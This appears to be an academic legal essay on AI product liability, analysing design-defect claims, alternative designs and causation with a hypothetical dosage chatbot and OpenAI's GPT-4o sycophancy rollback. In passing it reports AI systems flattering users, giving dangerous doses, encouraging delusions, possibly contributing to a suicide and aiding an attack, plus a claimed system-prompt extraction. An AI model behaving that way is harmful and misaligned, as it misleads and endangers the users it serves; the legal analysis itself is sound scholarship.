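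A company can hardly call the previous version of its model an infeasible alternative when it was running that version a week before the update. If OpenAI had kept both versions, an expert for a user injured by the update could give them the same messages and compare the answers. The user would not have to find out what made the older weights safer.

This is an advantage because the cause is uncertain. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. They included new ways of using memory and fresher data, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first explanation, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was the vaguer one that it had "focused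 too much on short-term feedback". Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the withdrawal, and to have found differences that might also explain the flattery. A claimant who proposed removing the ratings signal would have to prove that the signal caused the problem, but one who proposed the earlier version would not have to identify the cause.

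OpenAI's tests would help her in some ways. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so it would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. Yet none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy specifically. The new version generally did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later described this as "the wrong call".

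But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so its account contains no figures for how often either version encouraged a user to do something dangerous. OpenAI says only that the older version gave "more balanced responses". The claimant would need to measure the difference herself. The company could also argue that going back to the older version deprived other users of improvements.

This alternative is available only when an update made the model less safe. If the dosage chatbot gave dangerous advice from its first day, it has no safer earlier version, and an older model from the same company might be wrong about doses more often.

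### When a training method is a design

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the withdrawal, OpenAI promised work on "core training techniques and system prompts to explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy", but it did not specify which examples, rewards or settings would achieve that goal. OpenAI had written the goal down long before the update. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. The update was still sycophantic, and OpenAI concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own".

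A claimant who says that the dosage company should have "trained the chatbot to be safer" has the same problem. Two workshops told to join a car's front and rear subframes with a steel beam of a certain size will build much the same thing, but two teams told to make a chatbot safer may produce models that behave quite differently, and one could be worse than the original.

A fine-tuning run counts as a design if another team could repeat it and roughly predict the result. For the dosage chatbot, the claimant's expert might start from the company's saved model and fine-tune it on 20,000 medicine questions with answers checked by pharmacists. The expert would record the examples, any rewards, the type of fine-tuning and the settings, and would repeat the run with different random seeds. If five runs produced models that gave between 0.8 and 1.2 dangerous answers per 10,000, compared with 4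 for the released chatbot, the alternative would be convincing, even without an explanation of what had changed inside the model. A spread from 0.5 to 6 would be much less convincing, since some runs would have made the chatbot more dangerous. The expert could address this by adding a step in which the company tests all five models and releases the best.

The Texas rule that an alternative need not exist yet is therefore less helpful here than it seems. An engineer can often calculate how a steel beam will behave, but hardly any calculation can replace a training run. Drake and Eberstadt, for example, found that steering a model away from a harmful direction during training made it more misaligned. Hecht dismissed the lift expert's opinion that an automatic descent would have saved Matak as "the mere ipse dixit of a credentialed witness", meaning that it rested only on the expert's word.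 An AI expert who predicted the result of a training run without doing it would invite the same response. Testing each change separately isn't enough either, since the changes in OpenAI's update had passed that kind of test.

The expert also has to check whether the alternative design would cause harm in other kinds of conversation. Suppose the fine-tuning prevents 15 injuries a year from dangerous doses but makes the chatbot too reassuring about symptoms. If the chatbot has 20 million conversations a year about symptoms, and the rate of dangerous answers in them rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, it gives 2,000 more dangerous answers. At the same injury rate of 1%, those answers injure 20 more people. Although the alternative would have made the claimant safer, it fails under the Texas rule because it would have made users as a whole less safe.

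Different training data is the hardest alternative to prove. The claimant could propose removing web pages that give wrong doses, but someone would have to identify those pages and then train a new model from scratch. Training a small trial model would be cheaper, but the full-sized one might behave differently. Removing the pages might also remove stories of accidental overdoses from which the model learned to recognise an overdose.

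This alternative can be economically feasible for the company yet far too expensive for anyone else to demonstrate. Suppose training the model costs $100 million and cleaning the data costs $1 million. The company was going to train the model anyway, so the safer design would have cost it only $1 million extra. The claimant has to test the design after the model is finished, so she would have to pay for both the cleaning and a new $100 million training run.

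### Judging the whole system by its safety record

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at NYU, has proposed a test for self-driving cars that would avoid much of this. *Rules of the Road*, NYU Law's 2017 summary of his proposal, explains that the cars share what they learn with the entire fleet. In effect, a single driver operates all of them, and a court can judge that driver by its overall record. If the data show that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, the manufacturer may avoid liability for crashes that happen while the system is working as designed. It would still have to warn buyers of the remaining risk, and it would remain liable for malfunctions and probably for hacking.

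If conventional cars have 4 crashes per million miles, the self-driving fleet would pass with 2. A pedestrian hit by one of its cars could not win by showing that another program would have noticed her, and nobody would need to explain why the network missed her. But the manufacturer would apparently pass even if it had rejected an inexpensive change that would have reduced the rate from 2 to 1, which is the kind of omission the risk-utility test is meant to catch.

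The test requires one main task, a clear kind of failure and a human record for comparison. A general-purpose model has none of these. It may write software, discuss a divorce and recommend a drug dose, and there is no sensible way to add up its mistakes as one adds up crashes. It is also hard to say whose record a companion chatbot should have to beat.

One could apply the test to a single use, such as questions about medicines, with pharmacists as the benchmark. Even then, the result could depend on which questions people ask. In the next example, a chatbot is much better than pharmacists at routine questions and slightly worse at difficult ones.

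| Dangerous answers per 10,000 | Pharmacists | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 4 | 1 |
| Difficult questions | 10 | 12 |
| All questions, if 90% are routine | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| All questions, if 50% are routine | 7 | 6.5 |

If nine questions in ten are routine, the chatbot is more than twice as safe as the pharmacists and passes, although people with difficult questions would be better off asking a pharmacist. If users start asking more difficult questions, it fails even though it hasn't changed. Cars have a mild version of this problem, because motorways are safer than city streets. But a carmaker knows roughly where people drive its cars, while the developer of a general-purpose model may have little idea what people will use it for next year.

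Aggregate records are still useful for a model with one well-defined job. They can also show that a general-purpose model is bad at a particular task, but not that it performs acceptably overall.

### Finished products and the procedures behind them

Ramakrishnan's more basic objection to design claims is that they direct jurors to the finished product when the fault may lie in how the company tested or supervised it. California's instruction on risk and benefit tells jurors to consider the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of "an alternative design". This instruction works if a system prompt told the model to please the user whatever the consequences, because the prompt is part of the design. But if the prompt was fine and the developer tested too little and missed a dangerous tendency in the weights, asking about an alternative design is a confusing way to ask how much testing the company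 should have done.

In other cases no design is at fault. The people a company employs to review suspicious uses of its model may fail to notice that someone is planning an attack. If people have to do this work, a different model would not have helped. How much they need to review depends on how well the automatic warnings work, so a jury should consider the review and the warnings together, as it can in a negligence case.

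Ramakrishnan adds that product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes. A developer might use an unreleased model internally as a sales agent, and the model might encourage a customer's delusions until he attacks his brother. The brother could sue for negligence but not for a defective product.

In many states a claimant can sue for both negligence and design defect, but in practice the finding on one claim may affect the other. In *Lambert v. General Motors*, the court held that jurors could not find the company negligent in designing its Blazer while also finding that the design was not defective. Ramakrishnan fears that questions about design could thus distort the negligence verdict too.

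Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, considers product law more flexible than this. Choi had similarly complained about the neglect of human processes, and Sharkey replies that a claimant can support a product claim by citing a developer's choices about training settings, data cleaning and testing. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the product framework still gives those choices the wrong significance.

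If two companies release identical models that cause identical injuries, both should win or both should lose on a design claim, because their products are the same. But if only one company tested its model properly, that company has a much better defence in negligence. This difference supports Ramakrishnan if the aim is to judge conduct. An injured person may still prefer a design claim, because she can examine the product without first finding out what happened inside the company.

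Sharkey argues that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A court can apply this test without tracing how the model produced the harm, because it only has to ask who was in the best position to prevent it. The dosage company could add a filter for, say, $2 million a year. If its users instead spent five minutes checking each of 5 million answers with a pharmacist, they would spend more than 400,000 hours, so the company is clearly the cheaper avoider.

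Courts can find the principle harder to apply. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered whether makers of equipment such as turbines and pumps should have warned about asbestos parts that others added later. Six justices thought they should have, and three thought the makers of the parts were better placed to warn. Both sides reasoned about who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Even when it is obvious who should have acted, that does not establish that a particular filter would have worked.

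Sharkey also compares AI with medicines, whose makers keep learning about the risks after approval, when far more people take them than took part in the trials. Lawsuits can reveal such information. OpenAI's experience supports the comparison, since its tests missed a problem that became clear within two days of general use. But Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue against treating all AI as a product, an approach they expect to be unworkable more often than not. They would use negligence for some applications, product liability for others, and strict liability or new legislation where those fit better. That seems sensible, because a design claim suits a consumer app that lacks a filter but not a careless reviewer.

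### Claims that need no alternative

The consumer-expectations test doesn't require the claimant to identify a better design, but she may not be able to use it. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half the states have abolished or restricted the test for design defects. Zarella argues that the test suits manufacturing defects, where buyers expect a product to match its design. Buyers often have no clear idea how safe a complex or new product ought to be, and some expect more than any maker could achieve.

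The test can also work against injured people. Users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the sycophantic version, and a company could cite such a reaction as evidence that its chatbot met their expectations. Bystanders may do even worse. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), the court dismissed a claim by a victim of a weapon made from a company's fertiliser because she could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A claim by a person harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot could fail for the same reason. Ramakrishnan prefers a standard of legitimate safety expectations in general, and notes that Europe arguably has one. Under the EU's 1985 directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "which a person is entitled to expect".

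Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, wants to revive the consumer-expectations test, partly to protect developers. An airbag's specification lists the physical conditions that should set it off, so an airbag can meet it and still fail to save someone. Developers usually specify AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so every harm the measure was meant to prevent is a departure from what the developer intended. Geistfeld argues that the 1998 Restatement would treat each such harm as a malfunction and impose strict liability, however good the measure was. He calls this a "perfection tax" on companies that try to make their systems safer.

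His remedy is to ask whether the system was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. The dosage company would not be liable for every dangerous answer that got past its filter if it had warned users that some would. Much would depend on what counts as adequate. A user could decide whether to phone a pharmacist if she were told that "about 3 in 10,000 answers about medicines are dangerous", but she would learn almost nothing from "AI can make mistakes". If courts accepted the vaguer warning, a company could lower consumers' expectations with one line of small print.

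The Restatement also raises the possibility of a narrow exception for products that are "so manifestly unreasonable", having little social value and a high degree of danger, that their maker should be liable even if no safer version was possible. An app that did nothing except tell teenagers how much cough medicine to take to get high might qualify. The dosage chatbot almost certainly would not, because most of its 5 million conversations a year are harmless and many are useful. The exception is even less promising for a claimant injured by a general-purpose model, because the company can weigh every useful thing the model does against the one answer that caused the injury.

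## Whether the precaution or the alternative would have prevented the harm

Even if a jury agrees that the dosage company should have added the filter, or that extra fine-tuning was a reasonable alternative design, the claimant must also show that the missing measure would probably have prevented her harm. How hard this is to show depends heavily on which failure she alleges.

### But-for causation and the skipped test

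Suppose the company released the chatbot without testing it on any questions about medicines. If the company had never released it, the claimant would not have read the dangerous dose, so the release is a but-for cause of her injury. But release is a but-for cause whenever a chatbot hurts someone, even if its developer spent a year testing it.

Tortious-aspect causation requires a narrower comparison. Ramakrishnan explains that the injury must result from the aspect of the conduct that made it unreasonably risky. Here that aspect is the missing test, so the jury must imagine the same company releasing its chatbot after a proper test. If the test would have missed the error, or the company would have ignored the result, the carelessness did not cause the claimant's injury.

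The requirement is familiar from road accidents. A man whose driving licence has expired hits a child who runs out from behind a van. The child would be unhurt if the man had stayed at home, as the law required him to do without a valid licence. But a valid licence would not have stopped the car any sooner, so the lack of one did not cause the accident.

The two tests are the same if the release was itself careless, because the careless act is then the whole conduct. They differ when the claimant accepts that the company could sell a health chatbot and objects only to how it prepared the product.

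### Two arguments from opacity

Gabriel Weil argues that this requirement will often defeat claims against AI developers. In his example, which Ramakrishnan retells, a model gives someone physically harmful advice, and she proves that its developer carelessly skipped some safety testing. She must then prove that more testing would have prevented her injury, perhaps because the developer would have held the model back or added safeguards. She may be unable to do so because nobody can trace the causal chain through the model. Weil sees this as another reason to make developers strictly liable, since she would then only have to prove that the model's advice caused her injury.

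In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Weil calls the required connection between breach and injury a "breach causation nexus". He expects design claims to require much the same connection, since a reasonable alternative design must also be one that would have prevented the injury.

Bathaee made an earlier and broader version of the argument in 2018. Courts usually establish causation with evidence about people, who leave emails and memos and can be cross-examined. A black-box AI makes decisions somewhat as people do but cannot communicate its reasons. Its makers may not have foreseen its decisions either, so a court can infer little about their conduct from what the AI did. Bathaee therefore proposes a sliding scale. The legal tests would stay roughly as they are when an AI only assists a human decision. When the AI acts autonomously, liability would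 depend on how transparent it was, what constraints its makers or users had placed on it, and how closely they had monitored it.

Bathaee is mostly concerned with foreseeability, while Weil identifies a harder problem. Even if a company knows that skipping a test is dangerous, the claimant may be unable to prove that the test would have helped her. The sliding scale doesn't solve this problem, because lax monitoring is evidence that the company was careless but doesn't show whether better monitoring would have caught this particular error.

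Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the burden of proving causation when it would otherwise shut out a whole category of people with plausible claims.

The argument also has a gap, because people can know that something makes a difference without being able to trace how. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, points out that doctors have no way of telling whether smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer. But epidemiologists can work out how probable it is that smoking was the cause by comparing smokers with non-smokers. The same reasoning applies when comparing two versions of a chatbot.

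### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an event would not have occurred without its suspected cause, given that both occurred. For the dosage claimant, the suspected cause is the omission of a safety measure. The condition that both occurred restricts the question to people whom the released chatbot injured.

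No experiment can directly measure the probability that a precaution would have prevented a dangerous answer, since nobody can observe the same conversation both with and without the precaution. But the error rates with and without it set limits on that probability. Suppose that in 10,000 conversations, the released chatbot gives 4 dangerous answers and a fine-tuned version gives 1. In the worst case for the claimant, the fine-tuned version's error occurs in one of the same 4 conversations, so fine-tuning would have prevented 3 of the 4 errors, or 75%. In the best case, it occurs in a conversation where the released chatbot answered safely, so fine-tuning would have prevented all 4.

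The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let *p* be the rate of harm under the actual design and *q* the rate under the alternative. At most *q* of the harm can be harm that would have happened under both designs. The alternative must therefore have prevented at least *p* − *q*, and dividing by *p* gives the share of actual victims it would have spared:

probability of necessity ≥ (*p* − *q*) / *p*

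The two sides are equal only if the alternative never causes harm that the actual design would have avoided. Tian and Pearl note that epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention", because exposure to the risk never protects anyone. Without this assumption, the formula gives only a minimum. The maximum is 1 unless harm is so common that *p* and *q* add up to more than 1, which is very unlikely for a product on the market.

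| Missing measure | Dangerous answers per 10,000, without and with it | Minimum probability of necessity | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra fine-tuning | 4 and 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Output filter | 4 and 3 | 0.25 | 1 |

The figures apply to injuries as well as dangerous answers, as long as a dangerous answer is equally likely to injure someone under each design. The two groups of conversations must also be comparable. If the company tried the fine-tuned version only on easy questions, part of the difference between the rates would be due to the easier questions.

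If the claimant relies on fine-tuning, she can prove that it would probably have prevented the harm. The probability is at least 0.75, and the civil standard requires only that it exceed 0.5. She does not need to know what fine-tuning would have changed inside the model.

If she relies on the filter, the rates don't settle causation, because the probability that it would have prevented the harm could be anything from 0.25 to 1. Omitting the filter may still have been careless under the Hand formula.

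Knowing how the filter works might settle the question against her. A filter that only blocks answers can hardly turn a safe answer into a dangerous one, so "no prevention" is a reasonable assumption and the probability is close to 0.25. That assumption is less certain if the chatbot writes a new answer whenever the filter blocks one, because the new answer could also be wrong. Either way, a copy of her conversation would be better evidence than the rates, because someone could run the answer she received through the filter.

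The rarity of dangerous answers does not count against the claimant, because she has already received one. The company's lawyer may stress that the chatbot gives dangerous advice only 4 times in 10,000 and is therefore very unlikely to harm any given user. That argument concerns what Tian and Pearl call the "probability of sufficiency", which is the probability that someone who had avoided both the exposure and the harm would have suffered the harm if exposed. For a user who got a safe answer from the fine-tuned chatbot, the chance that the released one would have given her a dangerous answer is only 3 or 4 in 10,000. This is different from the chance that fine-tuning would have prevented the claimant's harm.

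### When retraining moves the errors around

Because fine-tuning can change a model's answers to many kinds of questions, the fine-tuned chatbot will probably make some errors in conversations that the released chatbot handled safely. If half of its errors are new in this way, only 0.5 of the original 4 errors per 10,000 conversations would remain. Fine-tuning would have prevented the other 3.5, so the probability of necessity would be 3.5 / 4, or 0.875.

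In the extreme case, the probability of necessity can be 1 even though the alternative is no safer. Suppose the company had retrained its chatbot in a way that left the error rate at 4 in 10,000 but moved every error to a different conversation. Every actual victim would have been safe, so the probability of necessity is 1, but the alternative would have injured just as many other people.

*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example in which the product is safer than the alternative. In one half of a population, a treatment raises the rate of harm from 10% to 40%, and in the other half it lowers the rate from 80% to 10%. If 100 people from each half are treated, 40 in the first group and 10 in the second are harmed. Only 10 in the first group would have been harmed without the treatment, so at least 30 of the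 50 victims would have been unharmed without it. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 0.6, although the treatment reduces the overall rate of harm from 45% to 25%.

Similarly, whenever a company replaces a chatbot with a safer one, a few users will be harmed who would have been safe with the old version. They may be able to prove but-for causation using the old version as the alternative design, but it would be odd to blame the company for abandoning a more dangerous product. The Texas rule against alternatives that create equal or greater dangers for other people avoids this result.

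It is hard to say what the claimant would have experienced with a retrained model, even though retraining may seem to help her case because new errors push the probability above the minimum. If experts fine-tuned the model five times with different random seeds and put her question to each version 100 times, four versions might never give a dangerous answer while the fifth gave one 30 times. The average is 6%, but the company would have released only one version, and nobody knows which.

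Her conversation would also have taken a different course. A fine-tuned model might have asked for her weight before it answered, or told her to call a pharmacist, and she would then have typed something else. After a few exchanges, the two conversations might have had little in common. Replaying her original messages to the fine-tuned model would not show what would have happened, because some of those messages were replies to things that model would never have written.

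*Liability regimes in the age of AI* also lists continued learning after release among the features of some AI systems that could make causation hard to prove, even when a cooperative defendant hands over documentation, training data and logs. If a system has kept learning since the accident and nobody saved the earlier version, even the actual design may no longer be available for comparison.

### The doubling of risk

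Courts have dealt with such probabilities for decades in toxic substance cases. Lawyers in these cases distinguish general causation (whether a substance can cause a disease at all) from specific causation (whether it caused a particular person's disease). *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains the distinction for federal judges. General causation should be easy to prove in the dosage case, since the chatbot plainly can give dangerous advice.

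For specific causation, some courts require the claimant to show that exposure at least doubled the risk. This rule comes from the same formula. The relative risk is *p* / *q*, the rate of harm with exposure divided by the rate without it, and the minimum probability of necessity is 1 minus the inverse of the relative risk. A relative risk of 2 gives a minimum of 0.5, and a higher relative risk gives more. The dosage chatbot's relative risk is 4 compared with the fine-tuned version, but only 1.33 compared with the filtered version.

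*Cook v. United States* (1982) concerned a nerve disorder that some people developed after a swine flu vaccination. The court held that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, a given case was more likely than not due to the vaccine. The decision appears in *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a list on Schachtman Law, a defence lawyer's website. In 1994, the first edition of a federal manual for judges explained how to convert a relative risk into the probability that an exposure caused an individual's illness. According to Schachtman Law, defence lawyers quickly used this to argue that claimants must show a relative risk above 2. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2004 decision on silicone breast implants in which a federal court in California required proof of a doubled risk. But appeals courts rejected trial judges' reliance on doubling in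 the lawsuits over radiation from the Three Mile Island and Hanford nuclear sites.

A doubled risk is a good reason to find for a claimant who is typical of the people in the study, but a court has little reason to find against her just because the risk is less than doubled. Tian and Pearl call the rule a conservative reading of the civil standard, because the true probability can be much higher than the minimum. Broadbent argued in *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* (2011) that the rule works as a strict requirement only under biological assumptions that nobody has shown to hold for any important disease. When the relative risk is below 2, a court cannot determine from epidemiology alone whether causation is more likely than not, and should look at the other evidence.

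Some courts have been more sceptical of statistics. South Korea's Supreme Court decided that a statistical link between smoking and lung cancer does not establish what caused an individual smoker's cancer if he may have been exposed to other risks. Broadbent objects that this confuses probability with certainty. If smokers are 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, about 1 in 20 smokers with the disease would have developed it anyway, and the probability that smoking caused a typical smoker's cancer is at least 95%.

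The formula can also fail when exposure only makes harm happen sooner. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts treat an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later or not at all. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies early in the study, and his twin dies later but before the study ends. The other pair survive. A researcher who counts deaths finds one in each group, and therefore a relative risk of 1, even though the exposure made one person die sooner. A dangerous dose could likewise kill a patient in March who would otherwise have died of her illness in October, and a comparison of deaths over the whole year would not show the difference.

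The doubling rule can also distort incentives. When courts decide each case on the balance of probabilities, a company may pay nothing for omitting a modest safeguard and too much for omitting a powerful one. The dosage chatbot injures 20 people a year, and the filter would have spared 5 of them. If all 20 sue over the missing filter and have only the error rates as evidence, all 20 may lose, and the company would then pay nothing for $2.5 million of avoidable harm. If they sue over the missing fine-tuning instead, all 20 may win, and the company would then pay $10 million, even though the rates show only that fine-tuning would have spared 15 of them.

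### How the alleged breach changes the answer

The error rates compare one chatbot with another, which is enough if the claimant complains that the company should have fine-tuned the model. If she complains about a missing test, the test would have prevented the harm only if it had detected the problem, the company had acted on the result, and the fix had worked. Under either complaint, she would still have been harmed if she had found equivalent advice elsewhere, for example on a website with the same wrong dose.

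Suppose experts put the probability of detection at 0.8 and the probability that the company would have acted at 0.9. Suppose also that the fix is fine-tuning, with its minimum figure of 0.75, and that she had a 0.9 probability of not finding equivalent advice elsewhere.

| What the claimant says was careless | Calculation | Probability that she would have escaped injury |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the chatbot at all | 0.9 | 0.9 |
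| Failing to fine-tune it | 0.75 × 0.9 | 0.675 |
| Failing to test it | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.9 | 0.486 |
| Failing to add the filter | 0.25 × 0.9 | 0.225 |

On these figures, the woman's claim for the same injury succeeds if it is based on fine-tuning and narrowly fails if it is based on testing. Her lawyer faces a dilemma, because a skipped test is easy to explain to jurors but is several causal steps from the injury, while the decision to release the chatbot is only one step away but much harder to prove careless.

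Multiplying is correct only if each figure is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones happened. The figures must also describe cases like hers, in which the released chatbot did cause an injury. The steps do not have to be independent, but the result can be badly wrong if experts estimate each one separately and ignore the connections between them. For example, the errors a test detects most easily may also be the easiest to fix. If the fix would have worked in 85% of the cases in which the test found the problem and the company acted, the result for failure to test is 0.55 and she wins.

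A result of 0.486 is so close to one half that it should not decide a case. The 0.75 for the fix is a minimum, and the result exceeds one half if the true figure is just above 0.77. The 0.9 for acting on the test result is also debatable. A company can hardly argue to a jury that it might have found a dangerous fault and released the chatbot unchanged, since that would also have been careless. If the jury assumes that the company would have acted, the result is 0.54.

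Jurors are unlikely to multiply the probabilities of the four steps, which may help the claimant. Each step is much more likely than not, so a juror who considers them one at a time could easily accept the whole story without noticing that the doubts add up.

The claimant can also define the breach more broadly. One filter that catches a quarter of dangerous answers gives her a minimum of 0.25. Three filters that each catch a quarter of whatever reaches them would together stop 58%, which still gives her 0.52 after allowing for advice from elsewhere. Three omissions that are each too weak alone could therefore be enough together. But she would have to persuade the jury that a careful company would have used all three filters, and each extra filter prevents fewer injuries than the one before.

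### Whether the group's rates fit one user

All these figures describe an average victim, and the claimant may not be average. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* states that the probability for a group applies to an individual if she is a random draw from that group. Courts usually know more about a claimant than that she belongs to the group.

For the filter, this could be decisive. Suppose it compares each dose with a published list that covers most over-the-counter drugs but few prescription drugs. In a million conversations, the results might look like this:

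| Question about | Dangerous answers as released | With the filter | Minimum probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter drugs | 120 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Prescription drugs | 280 | 270 | 0.04 |
| All drugs | 400 | 300 | 0.25 |

A claimant who asked about a common painkiller has a strong case, while one who asked about a prescription heart drug has almost none unless she has other evidence, so the average of 0.25 describes neither. Zhang and colleagues prove that data on subgroups can also narrow the limits for the whole population. In their example of the treatment that harms one group and protects the other, splitting the population into those two groups raises the minimum from zero to 0.6.

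Each side will look for the subgroup of conversations that supports its case. The claimant's expert may point out that the claimant asked about a common painkiller, while the company's expert may point out that she misspelled its name and that the filter often misses misspelled names. Both facts are relevant, but each fact used to define the subgroup leaves fewer conversations to count, and a subgroup that matched hers in every respect would contain only her own conversation.

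Rates measured on test questions may not apply to her question either. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI*, AI systems that learn statistical patterns often perform badly when real conditions differ slightly from those in training. An image recognition system, for example, may fail to recognise an object in unfamiliar light. A fine-tuned chatbot might do very well on the pharmacists' carefully worded questions and much worse on a hurried message from a worried parent.

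The remaining errors may also be more harmful. Fine-tuning might remove the absurd doses that most users would have questioned anyway and leave the believable ones. If fine-tuning cut dangerous answers by three-quarters, but the remaining ones injured 2% of the users who received them rather than 1%, injuries would fall by only half. The minimum probability of necessity would then be exactly 0.5, and the plaintiff needs more than 0.5 to win.

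People who choose a product can differ from people who receive it in an experiment, and Tian and Pearl show how much this can matter with an imaginary lawsuit over a patient who died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 died without it, so the simple formula gives a probability of only 0.125 that the drug caused the death. Outside the experiment, where patients decided for themselves, 2 of 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, had already applied similar methods to product-safety litigation.

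According to the experiment, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. The patients who avoided it already account for all 28 deaths, so both of the users who died would have lived without it. The probability of necessity is therefore 1, eight times the figure from the experiment alone.

Tian and Pearl made up these numbers to illustrate the point, and real data would seldom be so tidy. But people who ask a chatbot about medicines may well differ from the volunteers in a company's trial. Some chatbot users have no doctor to ask, so they are less likely to have a mistake corrected before they act on it. Even a flawless experiment could therefore give the company the wrong answer for the people who rely on its product.

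### When a person makes the final decision

The dosage claimant only had to believe the chatbot and take the tablets. Causation is much harder to judge when a person makes a more deliberate choice, as in cases of suicide and misuse. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a child with an existing mental illness who dies by suicide after interacting with a chatbot and expects the evidence on causation to be unclear in many such cases. In its answer to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI alleges that Adam Raine already had a mental illness.

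A user's earlier illness does not settle whether a safeguard would have prevented their death. The illness makes it more likely that they would have died even without the chatbot's influence, but they may also be the kind of person a safeguard would have helped most. The relevant comparison is with the same vulnerable person using a chatbot that had the safeguard, not with a healthy person.

Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because people in distress may turn to companion chatbots more often. Users could then have a higher suicide rate even if the chatbots had no effect. Comparing two versions of the chatbot avoids this problem but still leaves uncertainty, because a safeguard can help some people and harm others. Suppose 10 in 100,000 distressed users die with the existing chatbot and 8 die with one that ends any conversation about suicide. The probability of necessity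 is then at least 0.2, which is its value if the safeguard would have saved 2 of the 10 and caused no deaths. But if it would have saved 6 of them and led to the deaths of 4 others who needed someone to talk to, the probability is 0.6. The death rates are the same in both cases, so a court cannot use them to determine which is true.

Misuse cases also depend on what the attacker would have done if the model had refused to help. Ramakrishnan imagines a case in which a model may have enabled someone to attack critical infrastructure, and the victims have to show that the attack would not have happened without it. If they complain about a missing safeguard, they need to know how the attacker would have responded to a refusal. He might have given up, reworded the request or switched to another company's model. Suppose there was a 0.9 probability that the safeguard would have refused his first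 request, a 0.7 probability that he would then have failed to get around it, and a 0.6 probability that he would then have found no adequate substitute. The product is 0.378, which is less than one half, so the victims lose even though the safeguard would probably have worked as its designers intended.

The figure for substitutes depends on how careful other developers are. If all developers leave out the same safeguard, each can argue that the attacker would have used a competitor's model, and the argument becomes more convincing the more careless the industry is. The attack might have been impossible if they had all taken reasonable care, but under tortious-aspect causation a court compares what happened with what would have happened if only the defendant had behaved better.

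## Experiments and records that can answer the question

An expert can estimate most of the probabilities the dosage claimant needs by running versions of the chatbot and counting the results. Some methods require only permission to send the chatbot questions, while others require the company's training data and a lot of computing power.

| Method | What it measures | What the expert needs |
|---|---|---|
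| Replaying the logged conversation | How often each version gives dangerous advice in the claimant's own conversation | The log, both versions and their settings |
| Comparing versions on a test set | Each version's error rate over many questions | Permission to send questions to both |
| Removing one safeguard or training step | What that part contributes | A system with parts that can be switched off, or models saved during training |
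| Retraining with several random seeds | How much the result of training depends on chance | Training data, code and computing power |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | Which documents may have taught the model an answer | The data, or a tool for searching it |
| Intervening on learned features | Whether an internal pattern controls the behaviour | The weights |
| Collecting field statistics | How often real users come to harm | Usage logs, complaints and injury reports |
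| Reconstructing an accident in simulation | Whether a different system would have avoided it | Accident records and the system's software |

### Replaying the claimant's conversation

According to the log, the claimant asked one question and received a dangerous dose. An expert sends the same question 200 times to the released chatbot and 200 times to the fine-tuned version, starting a new conversation each time. The answers vary because a chatbot picks its words partly by chance. The released version gives dangerous advice 46 times (23%) and the fine-tuned version 6 times (3%). Dividing the difference by the released version's rate gives the excess fraction:

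(0.23 − 0.03) / 0.23 ≈ 0.87

This is the minimum probability of necessity for her conversation. Chance may have affected the counts, but even the lower end of a standard 95% interval, about 0.70 to 0.94, is well above one half.

The true probability may be higher than the minimum, which allows for the possibility that the two versions tend to err on the same occasions. If their random choices are independent, the released chatbot's unsafe answer to the claimant does not change the probability that the fine-tuned version would have answered safely, which is 97%.

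The rates for all medicine conversations, 4 and 1 in 10,000, gave a minimum of only 0.75. They average over millions of questions, most of which carry almost no risk, while her question was more than 500 times as risky as the average. If every risky conversation were like hers, about 17 in 10,000 conversations would account for all the chatbot's dangerous answers. The replay is better evidence of what fine-tuning would have done for her, but the company had to decide for all its users, so the population rates are better evidence of whether it should have fine-tuned at all. Jurors could easily mistake the replay's rate for the population rate and conclude that the chatbot gets a quarter of all doses wrong.

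The expert also needs a complete record of the chatbot's exact version, system prompt and randomness setting, and of anything it had stored about the user or looked up online. If any of this is missing, the replay may differ from the original conversation. One warning sign is that the released version never repeats the dangerous answer in the replay.

### Where to restart a long conversation

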